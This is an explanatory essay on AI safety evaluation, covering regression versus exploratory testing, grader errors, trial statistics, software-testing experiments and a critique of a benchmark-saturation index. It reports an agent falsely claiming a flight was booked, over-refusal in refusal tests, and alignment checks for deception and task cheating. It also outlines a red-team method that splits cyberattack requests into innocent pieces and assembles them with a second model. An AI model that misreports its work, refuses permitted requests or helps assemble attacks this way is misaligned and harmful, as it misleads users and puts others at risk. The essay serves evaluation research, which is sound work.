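# Finding new failures and rechecking known ones in AI safety evaluation

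## What safety tests measure, and the two jobs they do

AI safety evaluation means testing an AI model for harmful or unreliable behaviour, usually before its developer releases it. Most of these models are large language models, which are programs trained on very large amounts of text. They answer questions, write software and increasingly work as agents, carrying out a job over many steps with tools such as a web browser. Testers look for failure modes, which are distinct ways a model behaves badly. For example, a model might explain how to make a weapon or falsely claim to have finished a task. Developers usually publish the results in a system card, a report released with the model.

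Safety testing does two jobs. Discovery is the search for failure modes that nobody has seen yet, and rechecking is confirming, each time the model changes, that known failures have not come back. Both jobs need the same experts, computers and days before release, so a lab has to decide how to divide them.

### The parts of a test

*Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a January 2026 guide from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, uses terms that fit most tests of this kind. A task is a single test with defined inputs and a rule for success. Each attempt at a task is a trial, and testers normally run several because a model's output varies from run to run. A grader is the code, second model or person that scores the attempt. The transcript is the complete record of a trial, including the model's reasoning and tool use. A suite is a collection of tasks with a common aim, and a standing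 suite is the fixed collection that a lab runs on every new model or version.

The guide distinguishes the transcript from the outcome, which is the state of the world when the trial ends. A flight-booking agent may end by telling the customer that the flight is booked, but it has succeeded only if the reservation exists in the database. A grader that checks only the closing message will pass an agent that says this without having booked anything.

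Graders can also be wrong. Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, a benchmark in which agents reproduce published research. An Anthropic researcher then found ambiguous instructions, tasks that nobody could reproduce exactly, and a grader that rejected "96.12" because it expected "96.124991…". With the bugs fixed and the model running in a less restrictive program, the score rose to 95%. Anthropic therefore does not take a score at face value until someone has read some of the transcripts.

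### Capability evaluations, regression checks and graduation

The guide divides evaluations by the pass rate a team should expect. A capability evaluation measures what an agent can do. It should start with tasks the agent struggles with, so the pass rate is low at first and has room to improve. A regression evaluation, or regression check, tests whether the agent can still do what it could do before. The agent should pass nearly 100% of the time, and a drop in the score is a sign that something has broken.

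Once an agent reliably passes a capability evaluation, the team can "graduate" its tasks to the regression suite, which runs continuously to catch any decline in performance. By then the evaluation is of little use for measuring progress because it has reached saturation, meaning that the best models score too close together, and too near the top, for the test to distinguish them.

Incidents are another source of regression checks. In teaching material for software teams, Anthropic advises the team responsible for each incident to write a test from it and keep that test in the suite permanently. In one worked example, an insurer's coding agent has a standing instruction never to log whole requests or responses, since these can hold personal data. One task has the agent add logging to a claims service, and five checks grade the work. An engineer then shortens the instructions and removes the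 logging instruction, which looks redundant because other safeguards already keep labelled personal data out of the logs. On the next run, the agent logs an entire response, including a customer's name and telephone number in a free-text field that nobody had labelled. The insurer's general privacy script passes the code, but somebody had anticipated this failure and written a check for whole responses. That check fails, and the change does not go through.

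Anthropic wrote this advice for people who build products, but the distinction also applies to safety. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are one model under two sets of safeguards, includes both kinds of test for suicide and self-harm. Fable 5.1 gave a harmless answer to 99.30% of single messages, but it behaved appropriately throughout in only 60% of longer conversations (±14 percentage points). Both figures are for the model without the instructions Anthropic adds in its consumer app; with them, the second figure rose to 94%. The single-message set has almost no room left to show improvement, so it is now mainly useful for detecting decline. The conversation set can still show improvement, although its margin is too wide to show that Fable 5.1 did better than Mythos 5, which scored 54%.

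### Two meanings of "passing"

In a refusal test, the tester sends requests that the model should decline, and a high score means good behaviour. Fable 5.1 gave a harmless response to 94.67% of harmful single messages across 16 policy areas and seven languages.

In a test of a dangerous ability, a high score means that the model can do the dangerous thing. Anthropic gave Mythos 5.1 a simulated set of social media platforms, with account bans and rate limits, and told it to run a campaign over several weeks to depress turnout for a candidate. The median score was 29.5 out of 32, and it was 28.5 in a second scenario, about inflaming social divisions. These scores come from a "helpful-only" variant, which has had less training to refuse harm. Anthropic uses it so that refusals do not hide what the model can do. The fully trained version refused the same tasks. One model can therefore score high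 on both ability tests and refusal tests, although a high score is bad for safety in the first and good in the second.

The difference matters when a test graduates to a standing suite. A refusal test that every new model passes makes a good regression check. Many tests of dangerous abilities are rule-out tests, in which a low score is evidence that the model lacks the ability. Once models score near the top, the lab can no longer use such a test to rule out the ability, and moving it into a standing suite does not change that.

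Tests that score refusals of harmful requests also need to check for unnecessary refusals, because a model that refused everything would score 100%. Anthropic pairs its harmful requests with benign ones on the same sensitive subjects and counts each refusal of a benign request as a failure. It had a milder version of this problem when it built web search tests for its consumer app. Testing only whether a model searches when it should can produce a model that searches for almost everything.

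### Testing without a script

A standing suite tests only for failures that someone has already imagined. To find others, labs rely on exploratory testing, in which testers choose each attempt based on earlier results rather than working through a preset list of cases. The best-known form is red teaming, where people or programs try to make a model misbehave.

Before the release of Fable 5.1, outside testers tried to get working cyberattacks from it by asking for generic, defensive or educational pieces without revealing the target or the overall aim. When a request did state the aim, the safeguards blocked it. Six of the ten sessions produced no working attack. The other four did, but only with help from a second, less capable model, which in three of them assembled the attack from Fable 5.1's innocent-looking output. Anthropic noted that every success took substantial manual iteration and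 expected that weaker models could do about as well on their own. The result therefore indicates only modest danger, but it does show a way around the safeguards that a list of single prompts would not include, because it takes several separate requests and a second model.

Some interactive tests fall between a script and free exploration. For Anthropic's longer test conversations, policy experts specify a simulated user's persona, objectives and tactics, and another Claude model plays that user. The scenario stays the same from release to release, but the wording depends on how the model under test replies. This makes scores roughly comparable over time, but the tests can only find failures in scenarios the experts thought of.

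Reading transcripts is a kind of exploration that turns up things a score leaves out. Anthropic's reviewers noticed that Mythos 5.1 sometimes helped before it had established what the user wanted, and sometimes relaxed a limit it had set earlier in the conversation. An appropriate-response rate records that such a conversation went wrong, but not how. Someone has to read the transcripts to see the pattern, and once they have described it, a test can be written for it.

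### How much a clean result proves

Since models vary from run to run, one success is weak evidence of reliability. Anthropic gives the example of an agent that succeeds in 75% of trials, which has about a 42% chance (0.75³) of passing three in a row. This variation also complicates regression checks. If a model passes each of 50 tasks 99% of the time, it will pass all 50 in only about 60% of runs, so a team that treats every failure as a regression will spend much of its time investigating random variation. In its example for software teams, Anthropic requires every task to pass but allows a lower threshold for a suite of 20 to 50 tasks.

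Refusals vary too. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) reports on running each prompt under 20 different settings on Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta. A single run agreed with the majority of the 20 for 92.5% of prompts, and three runs agreed for 95%. A majority is a lenient standard, since a prompt that drew harmful answers in five of the 20 runs would still count as refused. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) reports that about 5.5% of responses from another small model, Google's Gemma-3N-E4B-it, failed even at temperature zero, the setting that should make output most predictable. These figures don't transfer to the largest current models, but they are reasons to repeat a prompt before recording a refusal as settled.

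Suppose a lab runs 300 independent trials and sees no failures. If the true failure rate were 1%, the chance of 300 clean trials would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or just under 5%. The lab can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 1%. This is an example of the rule of three, under which the 95% upper limit on the rate is about 3/*n* after *n* trials without a failure. Medical researchers use the rule for side effects, but *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* warns that detecting no events does not mean a treatment is harmless, and that readers should look at how thoroughly the researchers searched.

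For AI models, the warning has two parts. First, the trials must be independent. Three hundred rewordings of one request, or 300 runs that share a fault in the test software, count as far fewer than 300 independent trials. Second, the limit applies only to situations like those tested. Three hundred safe answers to blunt requests in English don't establish a limit on the failure rate in long conversations in Hindi.

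Rarer harms take more trials to rule out, and a limit of one failure in 100,000 would take 300,000 clean trials. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how far a clean run on a benchmark of 520 prompts should shift a tester's beliefs. If the tester is deciding whether a model causes harm 1% or 0.5% of the time, a clean run divides the odds of the higher rate by about 14. If the choice is between 0.1% and 0.05%, it divides those odds by only about 1.3, which is close to no evidence.

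Kaur then applies the calculation to red teaming. If a campaign elicits harm from an unsafe model nine times in ten and from an acceptably safe one once in ten, a single failed campaign provides as much evidence of safety as roughly 4,400 clean prompts from a passive benchmark at a harm rate of 0.1%. The numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured those two rates for a real campaign. The calculation still gives a reason not to rely on attack success rate, the share of attempts in which an attacker gets the model to misbehave. An attack that works 90% of the time on both safe and unsafe models has a high success rate but doesn't help evaluators distinguish between them.

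### What is scarce

Red-team campaigns of that quality need skilled people. Anthropic says the alignment assessment of Mythos 5.1, which looked for behaviour such as deception and cheating on tasks, involved manual expert review of hundreds of transcripts and the generation of tens of thousands more, "drawing on many person-days of expert time". Outside evaluators can also lack capacity. In its survey response for the nonprofit Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades nine AI developers, OpenAI said that METR, an independent evaluation group, had chosen not to evaluate GPT-5.5 directly, partly for lack of capacity and partly because a longer joint project was already under way. Computing power is also limited. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all gave outside testers higher usage quotas than ordinary customers get, but still capped their usage.

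The time available before release may be the tightest limit on testing. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, a post by the blogger miclchen, lists published access times, which miclchen collected with the help of an AI model and spot-checked. METR received GPT-5 four weeks before its release in August 2025. The UK government's AI Security Institute had three working days with Claude Opus 4.6 in early 2026, while the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI considers at least 20 business days appropriate for most serious risks. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, gave no formal assessment of Opus 4.6 because developing the experiments it wanted would have taken too long. Three days can be enough to run a fixed suite of tests but is often too short to design a new experiment, so a short window favours rechecking known failures, regardless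 of what a lab would have preferred.

It is hard to find out how labs divide their effort between the two jobs. The Future of Life Institute's survey didn't ask about this, and when it asked for the number of technical safety staff, only the Chinese company Z.ai gave a figure ("10+"). Anthropic's description of its alignment work mentions "many person-days" but doesn't divide them between new and repeated tests. Some lab may have published its split elsewhere.

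## Software experiments comparing exploratory testing with prewritten test cases

Software testers have long disagreed about how much of a test to write down in advance. Researchers have run controlled experiments comparing exploratory testing with prewritten test cases, for which a tester documents the steps, inputs and expected results before running the test. The researchers count how many defects people find with each method in the same program.

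### Two student experiments on a text editor

Juha Itkonen, Mika Mäntylä and Casper Lassenius published the first such experiment in 2007. *Are Test Cases Needed?* (Itkonen and Mäntylä, 2013) describes its design in detail and reports a replication. In the original experiment, 79 master's students at Helsinki University of Technology tested jEdit, an open-source text editor. The researchers planted 25 defects in one set of features and 24 in another, in addition to the real defects already there. Each student wrote test cases for one set beforehand, worked through them in one 90-minute session, and explored the other set without test cases in another. Two groups did these sessions in opposite orders.

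The students found an average of 7.04 defects when exploring and 6.37 with prewritten test cases, but this difference was not statistically significant at the usual 5% level (p = 0.088). The prewritten cases led to twice as many false reports, a statistically significant difference. False reports were duplicates, reports that nobody could understand, and reports of defects that did not exist.

Many students in the first experiment complained that they had run out of time, which may have kept them from benefiting fully from their test cases. For the replication, Itkonen and Mäntylä removed the time limit and gave 51 students from a later year a few weeks to test a smaller set of jEdit's features. These students found slightly more defects with test cases, 6.06 on average against 5.47 with exploratory testing, but the difference was again not significant (p = 0.093). The difference was about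 a quarter of a standard deviation in both experiments, but in opposite directions. The replication had only a 39% chance of detecting a real difference of that size, so it can rule out a large advantage for either method but not a small one.

The two methods also found mostly the same defects. Together, the 51 students found 40 distinct defects by exploring and 44 with test cases. They found 46 in total, 38 of them with both methods. The researchers knew of 48 defects in these features, whereas testers of ordinary software can only estimate statistically how many failures remain undiscovered.

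Students again filed more false reports with test cases (2.90 per student) than with exploratory testing (1.84). Itkonen and Mäntylä suspect that testers following a script report each departure from the expected result without considering whether several have the same cause. The students had written the test cases themselves, so unfamiliarity with them can't explain the false reports.

### How preparation time changes the comparison

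The 2007 result is a tie only if the time spent writing test cases is excluded. Students spent an average of seven hours writing them, so the prewritten method took 8.5 hours in total, compared with 1.5 for exploration. In the replication, writing the cases took 14.1 hours and running them took 5.4, while exploration took 4.6 hours in total. Exploration found 1.49 defects per hour, compared with 0.33 for the prewritten method. Excluding the writing time raises the second figure to 1.32, and the difference is no longer significant.

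Afzal, Ghazi and colleagues (2014), in *An experiment on the effectiveness and efficiency of exploratory testing*, ran their experiment four times, once with 46 students and three times in companies, with 24 practitioners in all. Thirty-five people used each method, and no one used both. Everyone had 90 minutes to test jEdit, and the test-case group had to both write and run their cases in that time. Both groups had the same user guide and the same instructions on testing techniques.

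| Experiment | Hours per tester, exploring | Hours per tester, prewritten cases | Defects per tester, exploring | Defects per tester, prewritten cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2007 original | 1.5 | 8.5 (7 writing) | 7.04 | 6.37 |
| Itkonen and Mäntylä | 4.6 | 19.5 (14.1 writing) | 5.47 | 6.06 |
| Afzal and colleagues | 1.5 | 1.5 (writing included) | 8.34 | 1.83 |

The explorers found 292 defects and the test-case group found 64. The difference was about two standard deviations (Cohen's d = 2.07), where researchers usually call 0.8 large. Exploration was ahead at every level of difficulty, which Afzal and colleagues measured by how many inputs or conditions a tester had to combine to trigger the defect. For defects that were visible at once, the counts were 73 and 22. They were 117 and 27 for defects that needed one input, 72 and 11 for two, and 30 and 2 for three or more. Severe and critical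 defects made up 45% of what the explorers found and 26% of what the other group found. (These breakdowns cover 62 of the test-case group's 64 defects.)

The replication suggests that the deadline explains much of exploration's advantage in finding subtle and serious defects. Its students had weeks to write their test cases, and they made 16 finds in the hardest category using them, compared with 12 by exploring. The mix of severities was almost the same under both methods. Afzal and colleagues suggest that someone who has to write and run test cases in 90 minutes will probably cover only the simplest combinations.

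Their figures for false reports are less useful because they are inconsistent. The reported totals are 27 for exploration and 44 for test cases, which is not a significant difference, but the separate exploration counts for students and practitioners add up to 44, not 27.

In the replication, running the finished test cases by hand took longer than exploring from scratch. At those rates, the prewritten method would always take more time overall, even if the time spent writing the cases were spread over many rounds. Reuse saves labour when a machine runs the cases. It can also be worth the extra time when an organisation needs to repeat the same test so that it can compare results. Itkonen and Mäntylä acknowledge benefits of this kind, including repeatability and better tracking of what testers have covered, and expect them to grow with the number of regression rounds.

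### Bolton's criticism of the 2007 study

In DevelopSense's *Defect Detection Efficiency*, Michael Bolton, a software testing consultant who advocates exploratory testing, criticized the 2007 study. His most serious objection was that its headline comparison left out the seven hours spent writing test cases, which the paper did not mention until the eighth of its ten pages. Both later experiments support this objection, since exploratory testing did far better than prewritten test cases once the researchers counted the writing time.

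Bolton also objected that the testers were novices, 63 of whom had never tested software before, and argued that unskilled testers would do about equally badly with either method. One commenter replied that computer science students are not typical novices, because they know how an application should work. Afzal and colleagues' practitioners, who averaged about four years of testing experience, provide some evidence on whether experience matters. Both they and the students found far more defects when exploring. Practitioners averaged 10.0 defects when exploring and 2.6 with test cases, while students averaged 7.5 and 1.4. The practitioners' lead over the students was not significant under either method, but there were only 12 practitioners per method, and testing a text editor gives professionals little chance to use specialist knowledge.

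Bolton noted that the 2007 paper mentioned no training in exploratory methods. Itkonen and Mäntylä later reported that students in both years had a 90-minute lecture on exploratory testing. However, the students had several more lectures on designing test cases, so Bolton's criticism still has some force.

A further objection was that "exploratory" and "scripted" are two ends of a scale. A tester may start from a list of prepared tests and leave it when something odd turns up. *Exploratory Testing* (2017) took the same view and reported focus groups in which experienced testers from four Swedish companies rewrote an existing test case at several levels of exploration and discussed which levels suited their work. Even the exploratory testers in the jEdit experiments had a charter, a short document listing the features to cover and the kinds of problem to look for. The experiments therefore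 compare two points on the scale and do not show whether an approach between them would work better.

Bolton's objection about cycles remains unanswered. Exploratory testers normally return to the same area several times, using what they learn in an early session to plan a deeper one. The 2007 study and both of its successors allowed only one round, so they may understate what exploration can do. They also leave out retesting a new version of a program, which is what people keep test cases for.

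Bolton declined to cite the 2007 study as evidence of a fivefold advantage for exploratory testing over prewritten test cases, because the study had too many flaws to support either method.

### What repeated tests find

Evidence about later rounds of testing comes from companies' records of their own tests. Testers often expect a fixed set of tests to find fewer and fewer new defects as it is repeated. They call this the "pesticide paradox", a phrase from Boris Beizer's 1990 textbook *Software Testing Techniques*. *Is there a Pesticide paradox in testing?* (2011), a tester's blog post, traces the phrase to Beizer's broader claim that any method of preventing or finding bugs leaves behind subtler ones that the method can't catch. The post argues that neither version is really a paradox, because a test naturally passes once programmers have fixed the bugs it exposed, and programmers also learn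 to avoid the mistakes that make it fail.

Adding new test cases of the same kind should help if the problem is that the tests are old. But if Beizer is right that the problem is the method, those new cases will miss the same subtle bugs, and the team needs a different method.

*Do System Test Cases Grow Old?* (Feldt, 2013) measured how the failure rate of test cases changes with age, using 1,620 tests of an industrial system with more than a million lines of code. The company had run these tests a total of over half a million times in two and a half years. New tests failed relatively often, and their failure rate declined as they aged. Feldt estimated the half-life of a test case at between 5 and 12 months. The company kept running the old tests about as actively as before, so neglect does not explain the decline.

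In *Taming Google-Scale Continuous Testing* (2017), Memon, Gao and colleagues at Google studied a month of test results from early 2016 to learn which tests the company's system could run less often. The system ran about 150 million tests a day but couldn't test every code change separately, because a new one arrived about every second. It tested changes in batches instead, and programmers sometimes waited up to nine hours for a result.

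Of about 5.5 million tests, 91% passed at least once and never failed during the month. According to the paper's summary, only 63,000 ever failed, but its detailed table lists 115,160 tests that both passed and failed. Some 47,000 of those were "flaky", meaning they can pass or fail on identical code, for instance because a server is slow to respond. The other 68,466 tests, or 1.23% of the total, had detected a real breakage or a real fix.

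Memon and colleagues then looked at what made a failure more likely:

- **Distance from the change.** Google's code forms a network in which some parts depend on others. Tests more than ten steps away from the edited file hardly ever detected a breakage. In a simulation, running only the tests within ten steps saved 42% of the computing resources and missed nothing.
- **Number of authors.** Files that three or more people had recently edited broke tests considerably more often than files with one or two authors. Files with two authors did better than files with one, perhaps because the two checked each other's work.
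- **Type of file.** About 60% of C++ source files were in a change that switched a test from pass to fail or back, against 40% of Java files.
- **Frequency of editing.** Of the files that programmers had edited 42 times, 77% were in at least one such change, while very few of the files edited once were.

The last result is partly due to the number of edits, since a file with 42 edits has 42 chances to break something. A constant risk of about 3.4% per edit would produce the 77%.

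A regression test that rarely fails can still be useful, but a team looking for new problems should probably spend its next hour on something else. Itkonen's 2011 dissertation, *Empirical studies on exploratory software testing*, cites several authors who found that manual testing uncovers most new defects, even at companies that also run automated tests.

A newer approach is to write tests for a single code change. *Harden and Catch for Just-in-Time Assured LLM-Based Software Testing* (2025) uses the term "hardening test" for an ordinary regression check, which passes on the current version. In *Just-in-Time Catching Test Generation at Meta*, Becker, Chen and colleagues (2026) estimate that such a test will fail on only about 1% of the code changes it is run on. They compared hardening tests with a system in which a language model reads a proposed change, infers the programmer's intent and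 lists ways the change could go wrong. For each risk, the system writes a deliberately faulty version of the code and generates tests that distinguish it from the original. It then runs those tests on the real change.

These targeted tests flagged 7.9% of changes, compared with 1.6% to 3.6% for hardening tests. A flagged change may alter behaviour on purpose, so the team asked engineers about 41 of the flags. The engineers confirmed eight as real defects, four of which would have caused serious failures. Dismissing a false alarm took an engineer only a few minutes, so the proportion of false alarms was tolerable.

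A regression test based on a program's current behaviour may record a fault as the correct answer. The test then passes while the fault remains and fails when someone fixes it. *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing* (2026) reports an experiment in which researchers planted faults in 145 past code changes to three scientific software projects and had language models write regression tests. Between 8% and 17% of the tests recorded the fault as correct, while only 2.4% to 4.8% revealed it. Most of the tests that recorded the fault as correct (83% to 91%) persisted through later versions of the code.

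### What carries over to AI models

Of the lessons from these experiments, the one about preparation applies most directly to AI safety evaluation. If a tester has a few days with an unfamiliar model and no tests ready, the jEdit results support exploring rather than writing a new suite. The experiments compared exploring with writing and running new cases, but a lab that already has a suite and is short of time is choosing between exploring and running existing cases, which is mostly automated.

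The experiments measured first-time defect finding but not rechecking, because nobody changed the program to fix a defect and then tested it again. Afzal and colleagues say exploration may be a poor choice when regression testing needs exact repeatability, but they also say they have no evidence either way. The results therefore give a reason to include exploration in a safety budget but can't show how large its share should be.

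jEdit also gave the same output for the same input, so a tester who had found the steps that triggered a failure could normally reproduce it. A language model's output varies, so a tester who sees a bad answer must repeat the request to learn how common the failure is, and trying many situations once each will miss failures that are rare within each one.

Variable output also weakens the pesticide paradox. Rerunning a test on an unchanged text editor gives no new information, but extra trials of an old test on an unchanged model can expose a failure that the first few missed. They can also produce false alarms, as Google's flaky tests did.

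Google saved the most money by tracing which tests depended on an edited file and skipping the rest. AI labs would find this harder, because further training can change a model's behaviour in areas nobody meant to change, and no dependency map shows which safety tests a lab can skip afterwards. A lab can still guess where a change is risky and write tests for it, as Meta's system did for code, but it has weaker grounds for skipping other tests.

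The jEdit features also had many defects, about half of them planted. Itkonen and Mäntylä warn that their results may not hold where defects are scarce. They suggest, but had not tested, exploring first to clear out most of the problems and then using more rigorous methods on the few that remain. For AI safety, the warning applies most to severe failures, which may be rare enough that a tester exploring for 90 minutes would see none.

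## A study of 60 benchmarks: how saturation is measured and what predicts it

Software tests pass or fail, so a team can see when an old one has stopped finding anything. This is harder to see with a benchmark, a fixed set of questions or tasks that developers use to compare their models, because the result is usually a percentage. A model that scores 95% may be no more capable than one that scores 93%.

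*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, ICML, 2026) proposes a way to measure saturation and applies it to 60 benchmarks. It rates 29 of them as highly saturated, but that number depends heavily on one choice in the formula.

### Choosing the benchmarks

Akhtar and colleagues began with 61 reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Alibaba and other large developers published between January 2022 and November 2025. These reports mentioned 190 benchmarks. The researchers kept those that appeared in at least five reports, were text-only, and had public documentation, a clear scoring method and a leaderboard (a public table of scores) that covered enough models. They added two benchmarks from a search of highly cited papers and looked for others to fill gaps, such as multilingual tests. A team of 23 then recorded each benchmark's properties, including its age, its size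 and who wrote the questions, and a second person reviewed each entry.

The sample consists of popular benchmarks, most of which test knowledge, reasoning, coding or translation. One of the few safety tests is AIR-Bench, which takes its risk categories from regulations and company policies. The results therefore apply to safety testing mostly by analogy.

### Saturation and stagnation

Akhtar and colleagues call a benchmark saturated when its top scores are too close to tell apart and near the highest the benchmark allows. They call it stagnated if the top scores are that close but still have room to rise. A new kind of model may score clearly higher on a stagnated benchmark and make it useful again. Akhtar and Reuel's slides for *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (2026) give the first version of ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, as an example. Human performance is not part of the definition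 of saturation, because a benchmark can still separate models that all do better than people.

Nobody knows a benchmark's highest possible score, because errors in the answer key and ambiguous questions can put it below 100%. Akhtar and colleagues use the best score any model has achieved as a stand-in. The best model is always at a ceiling defined this way, so in practice their index measures only how close together the top scores are. For example, the top five models on LiveBench were within 1.09 points of each other at about 79%. LiveBench's index is 0.99 out of a possible 1, although Akhtar and colleagues describe it as a case of stagnation. The 29 "saturated" benchmarks therefore include both benchmarks where models are near the highest possible score and benchmarks where progress has stalled below it.

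In *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, Majumdar (2026) argues that some low plateaus are permanent. The paper defines a task's reliability ceiling as I(X;Y)/H(Y), where H(Y) is the uncertainty about the right output before seeing the input, and I(X;Y) is how much of that uncertainty the input removes. The ceiling is 1 for a formal proof, because the problem determines what counts as correct, but lower for a short story, because the prompt doesn't determine what a reader will like. Extra information, such as retrieved documents, can raise the ceiling for some tasks, but it can't fully determine the right output when that depends on taste.

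Majumdar then applied the index from Akhtar and colleagues to benchmarks of different types. The highly saturated mathematics benchmarks all had near-perfect top scores. Natural Questions and QuAC, two question-answering sets with more ambiguous questions, were highly saturated with top scores well below perfect, as were most of the writing benchmarks. This fits the theory, but a plateau caused by a missing ability would look the same on a leaderboard.

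### Calculating the index

The calculation uses the best score *s*₁, the fifth-best score *s*₅ (both as fractions) and the number of items *n*.

1. **Find the uncertainty in each score.** A model would score slightly differently on another sample of similar items. The usual standard error for this is √(*s*(1 − *s*)/*n*). Akhtar and colleagues replace *n* with an "effective" size, *n* to the power 0.5, which is its square root. They do this so that the result doesn't depend too strongly on the size of the test.
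2. **Combine the two uncertainties.** The standard error of the gap is SE = √(*s*₁(1 − *s*₁)/√*n* + *s*₅(1 − *s*₅)/√*n*).
3. **Divide the gap by its standard error.** This gives the normalised gap, *R* = (*s*₁ − *s*₅)/SE.
4. **Convert *R* to a number between 0 and 1.** The saturation index is exp(−*R*²). It is 1 when the top five scores are identical and falls quickly as they spread out.

Akhtar and colleagues sort the index into five categories, which correspond to these values of *R*:

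| Saturation | Index | *R* |
|---|---|---|
| Very high | 0.9 or more | up to 0.32 |
| High | 0.7 to 0.9 | 0.32 to 0.60 |
| Moderate | 0.3 to 0.7 | 0.60 to 1.10 |
| Low | 0.01 to 0.3 | 1.10 to 2.15 |
| Very low | below 0.01 | above 2.15 |

Suppose a benchmark has 10,000 items, a best score of 95% and a fifth-best score of 93%. Its effective size is 100, so the standard error of the gap is about 3.4 percentage points. *R* is 2/3.4, or about 0.60, and the index is about 0.70, which barely counts as high saturation.

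### What the square root does

With the full 10,000 items in the formula, the standard error in this example shrinks to about 0.34 points, *R* rises to about 6, and the index falls to practically zero. By ordinary statistical standards, a gap of six standard errors is far too large to be chance. The benchmark clearly separates the best model from the fifth-best, even though it counts as highly saturated under the published formula.

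The same change lowers the index on every benchmark whose top scores differ, because it multiplies *R* by the fourth root of *n*. All five benchmarks for which Akhtar and colleagues give worked figures would move to a less saturated category. Of the three they rate as high or very high, only LiveBench would still count as highly saturated, and only narrowly. This suggests that far fewer than 29 of the 60 benchmarks would be highly saturated without the square root.

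The other version is not necessarily correct. The table below covers the five worked examples, and its last two columns show the same calculation with the full number of items.

| Benchmark | Items | Gap between first and fifth (points) | *R* | Index | *R*, full size | Index, full size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveBench | 1,000 | 1.09 | 0.11 | 0.99 | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| MATH-500 | 500 | 1.00 | 0.30 | 0.92 | 1.40 | 0.14 |
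| LiveCodeBench | 1,000 | 3.90 | 0.51 | 0.77 | 2.88 | below 0.001 |
| TruthfulQA | 817 | 6.70 | 0.78 | 0.55 | 4.15 | below 0.001 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 2,500 | 11.40 | 1.23 | 0.22 | 8.70 | below 0.001 |

MATH-500, a set of competition mathematics problems, is about as saturated as a benchmark can be, with its top five scores between 98.2% and 99.2%. But the index would put it in the "low" category if calculated with the full test size.

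The reason is that a benchmark's saturation is rated above "low" only if *R* is below 1.10. Researchers usually treat two scores as distinguishable only if *R* is above 1.96, and Akhtar and colleagues use that rule elsewhere in their paper. But at an *R* of 1.96, the index is only 0.02. Any benchmark with an *R* between 1.10 and 1.96 is therefore rated "low" even though its top models are statistically indistinguishable. Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions, is one of these. Akhtar and colleagues say it "retains strong discriminative power", although its *R* of 1.23 is below the 1.96 threshold. They also say that TruthfulQA's gap of 6.7 points exceeds the uncertainty, but the standard error they give for it is 8.6 points.

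Even equally good models would rarely get a high index if the standard errors were accurate. If five such models took a test and their errors were independent, the highest score would on average be about 1.6 standard errors above the lowest by luck alone, which gives an index of about 0.07.

The square root therefore makes models look more alike than they are, and the strict categories make them look more different. These effects roughly cancel out on a test of about 116 items, where the cut-off for high saturation matches the usual 1.96. On larger tests, the index can rate a benchmark as highly saturated even though its top models differ. On a test of 30 items, it can miss high saturation even when the top models can't be told apart.

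To find out whether a test still separates two models, a lab would do better to calculate a confidence interval for the difference in their scores directly. Both models answer the same items, so comparing them item by item is usually more precise than treating the two scores as independent. The lab also needs to look at the scores themselves before it adds a test to the standing suite. LiveBench has the highest index in the table, but it would make a poor regression check because the best models pass it only 79% of the time, and a new failure would be hard to notice among the old ones.

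### What predicts saturation

Of the 29 benchmarks with high saturation or above, 14 were in the "very high" category. Akhtar and colleagues looked for properties that distinguished them from the rest.

Older benchmarks were somewhat more saturated. Saturation was high in 42.9% of benchmarks released in the previous two years and 54.5% of those more than five years old. The average index was 0.51 for the youngest group, 0.52 for the middle one and 0.60 for the oldest. This trend was not statistically significant, although the paper's abstract presents it as a finding. Akhtar and colleagues attribute it to exposure, meaning that developers keep tuning their models against the same test and its questions leak into training data. That is plausible, but the figures are also compatible with age having little effect.

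After Akhtar and colleagues controlled for age, saturation was not significantly associated with a benchmark's popularity, measured by its citations (p = 0.12) and by the number of developer reports that used it (p = 0.73).

Larger tests had lower saturation, partly because of how the index is calculated. If the scores stay the same and the number of items rises 16-fold, *R* doubles, which alone could lower the index from 0.78 to 0.37. The effect is real in the sense that larger tests measure more precisely, but it would appear even if size made no difference to the models' scores.

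The study's clearest practical suggestion is to have experts write the questions. Expert-written benchmarks were less saturated than crowdsourced ones of similar age, and some, including ARC-AGI and BIG-Bench Hard, had lasted despite heavy use. But the crowdsourced benchmarks were considerably older overall, so it is hard to be sure how much of the difference is due to the experts.

Several common safeguards made no detectable difference:

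- **Keeping the test private.** Private benchmarks were about as saturated as public ones, but there were only eight of them, against 52 public ones. If four of the eight were saturated, the 95% confidence interval for the underlying rate would run from about 16% to 84%. The data can't support the paper's statement that hiding test data has "no protective effect".
- **Asking for open-ended answers.** The 31 open-ended benchmarks did no better than the 28 with fixed choices. These groups were similar in age and size, so this is a fairer comparison.
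- **Adding languages.** The 16 multilingual benchmarks were less saturated than the 44 in English only, but they were also 16 months younger on average, which may explain the difference.
- **Avoiding templates.** Benchmarks that generate many questions from one pattern did not differ significantly from the others (p = 0.10).

Akhtar and colleagues also fitted a regression that combined these properties. It accounted for about 88% of the variation in the index, and age and test size had the most consistent effects. The 88% figure measures how well the regression fits the same 60 benchmarks, not how well it would predict the index for new ones. A close fit is not very surprising when a regression uses this many properties on so few benchmarks.

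The analysis also uses only one snapshot of each leaderboard. Several of the hypotheses are about which benchmarks saturate *faster*, and testing them would require scores over time. Leaderboards also go out of date. In the paper's example for GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, Grok 4 is first with 87.7% and the fifth model has 82.9%. In May 2026, the research group Epoch AI described GPQA as "clearly saturated" in *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?*, and said the same of many classic tests of science, mathematics and coding.

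### Mastered task or worn-out test

A benchmark's scores alone can't show why it has saturated. Saturation is good news if models can now do the task, but a problem if the scores have bunched together for another reason, such as the test having too few items or models having learned its quirks.

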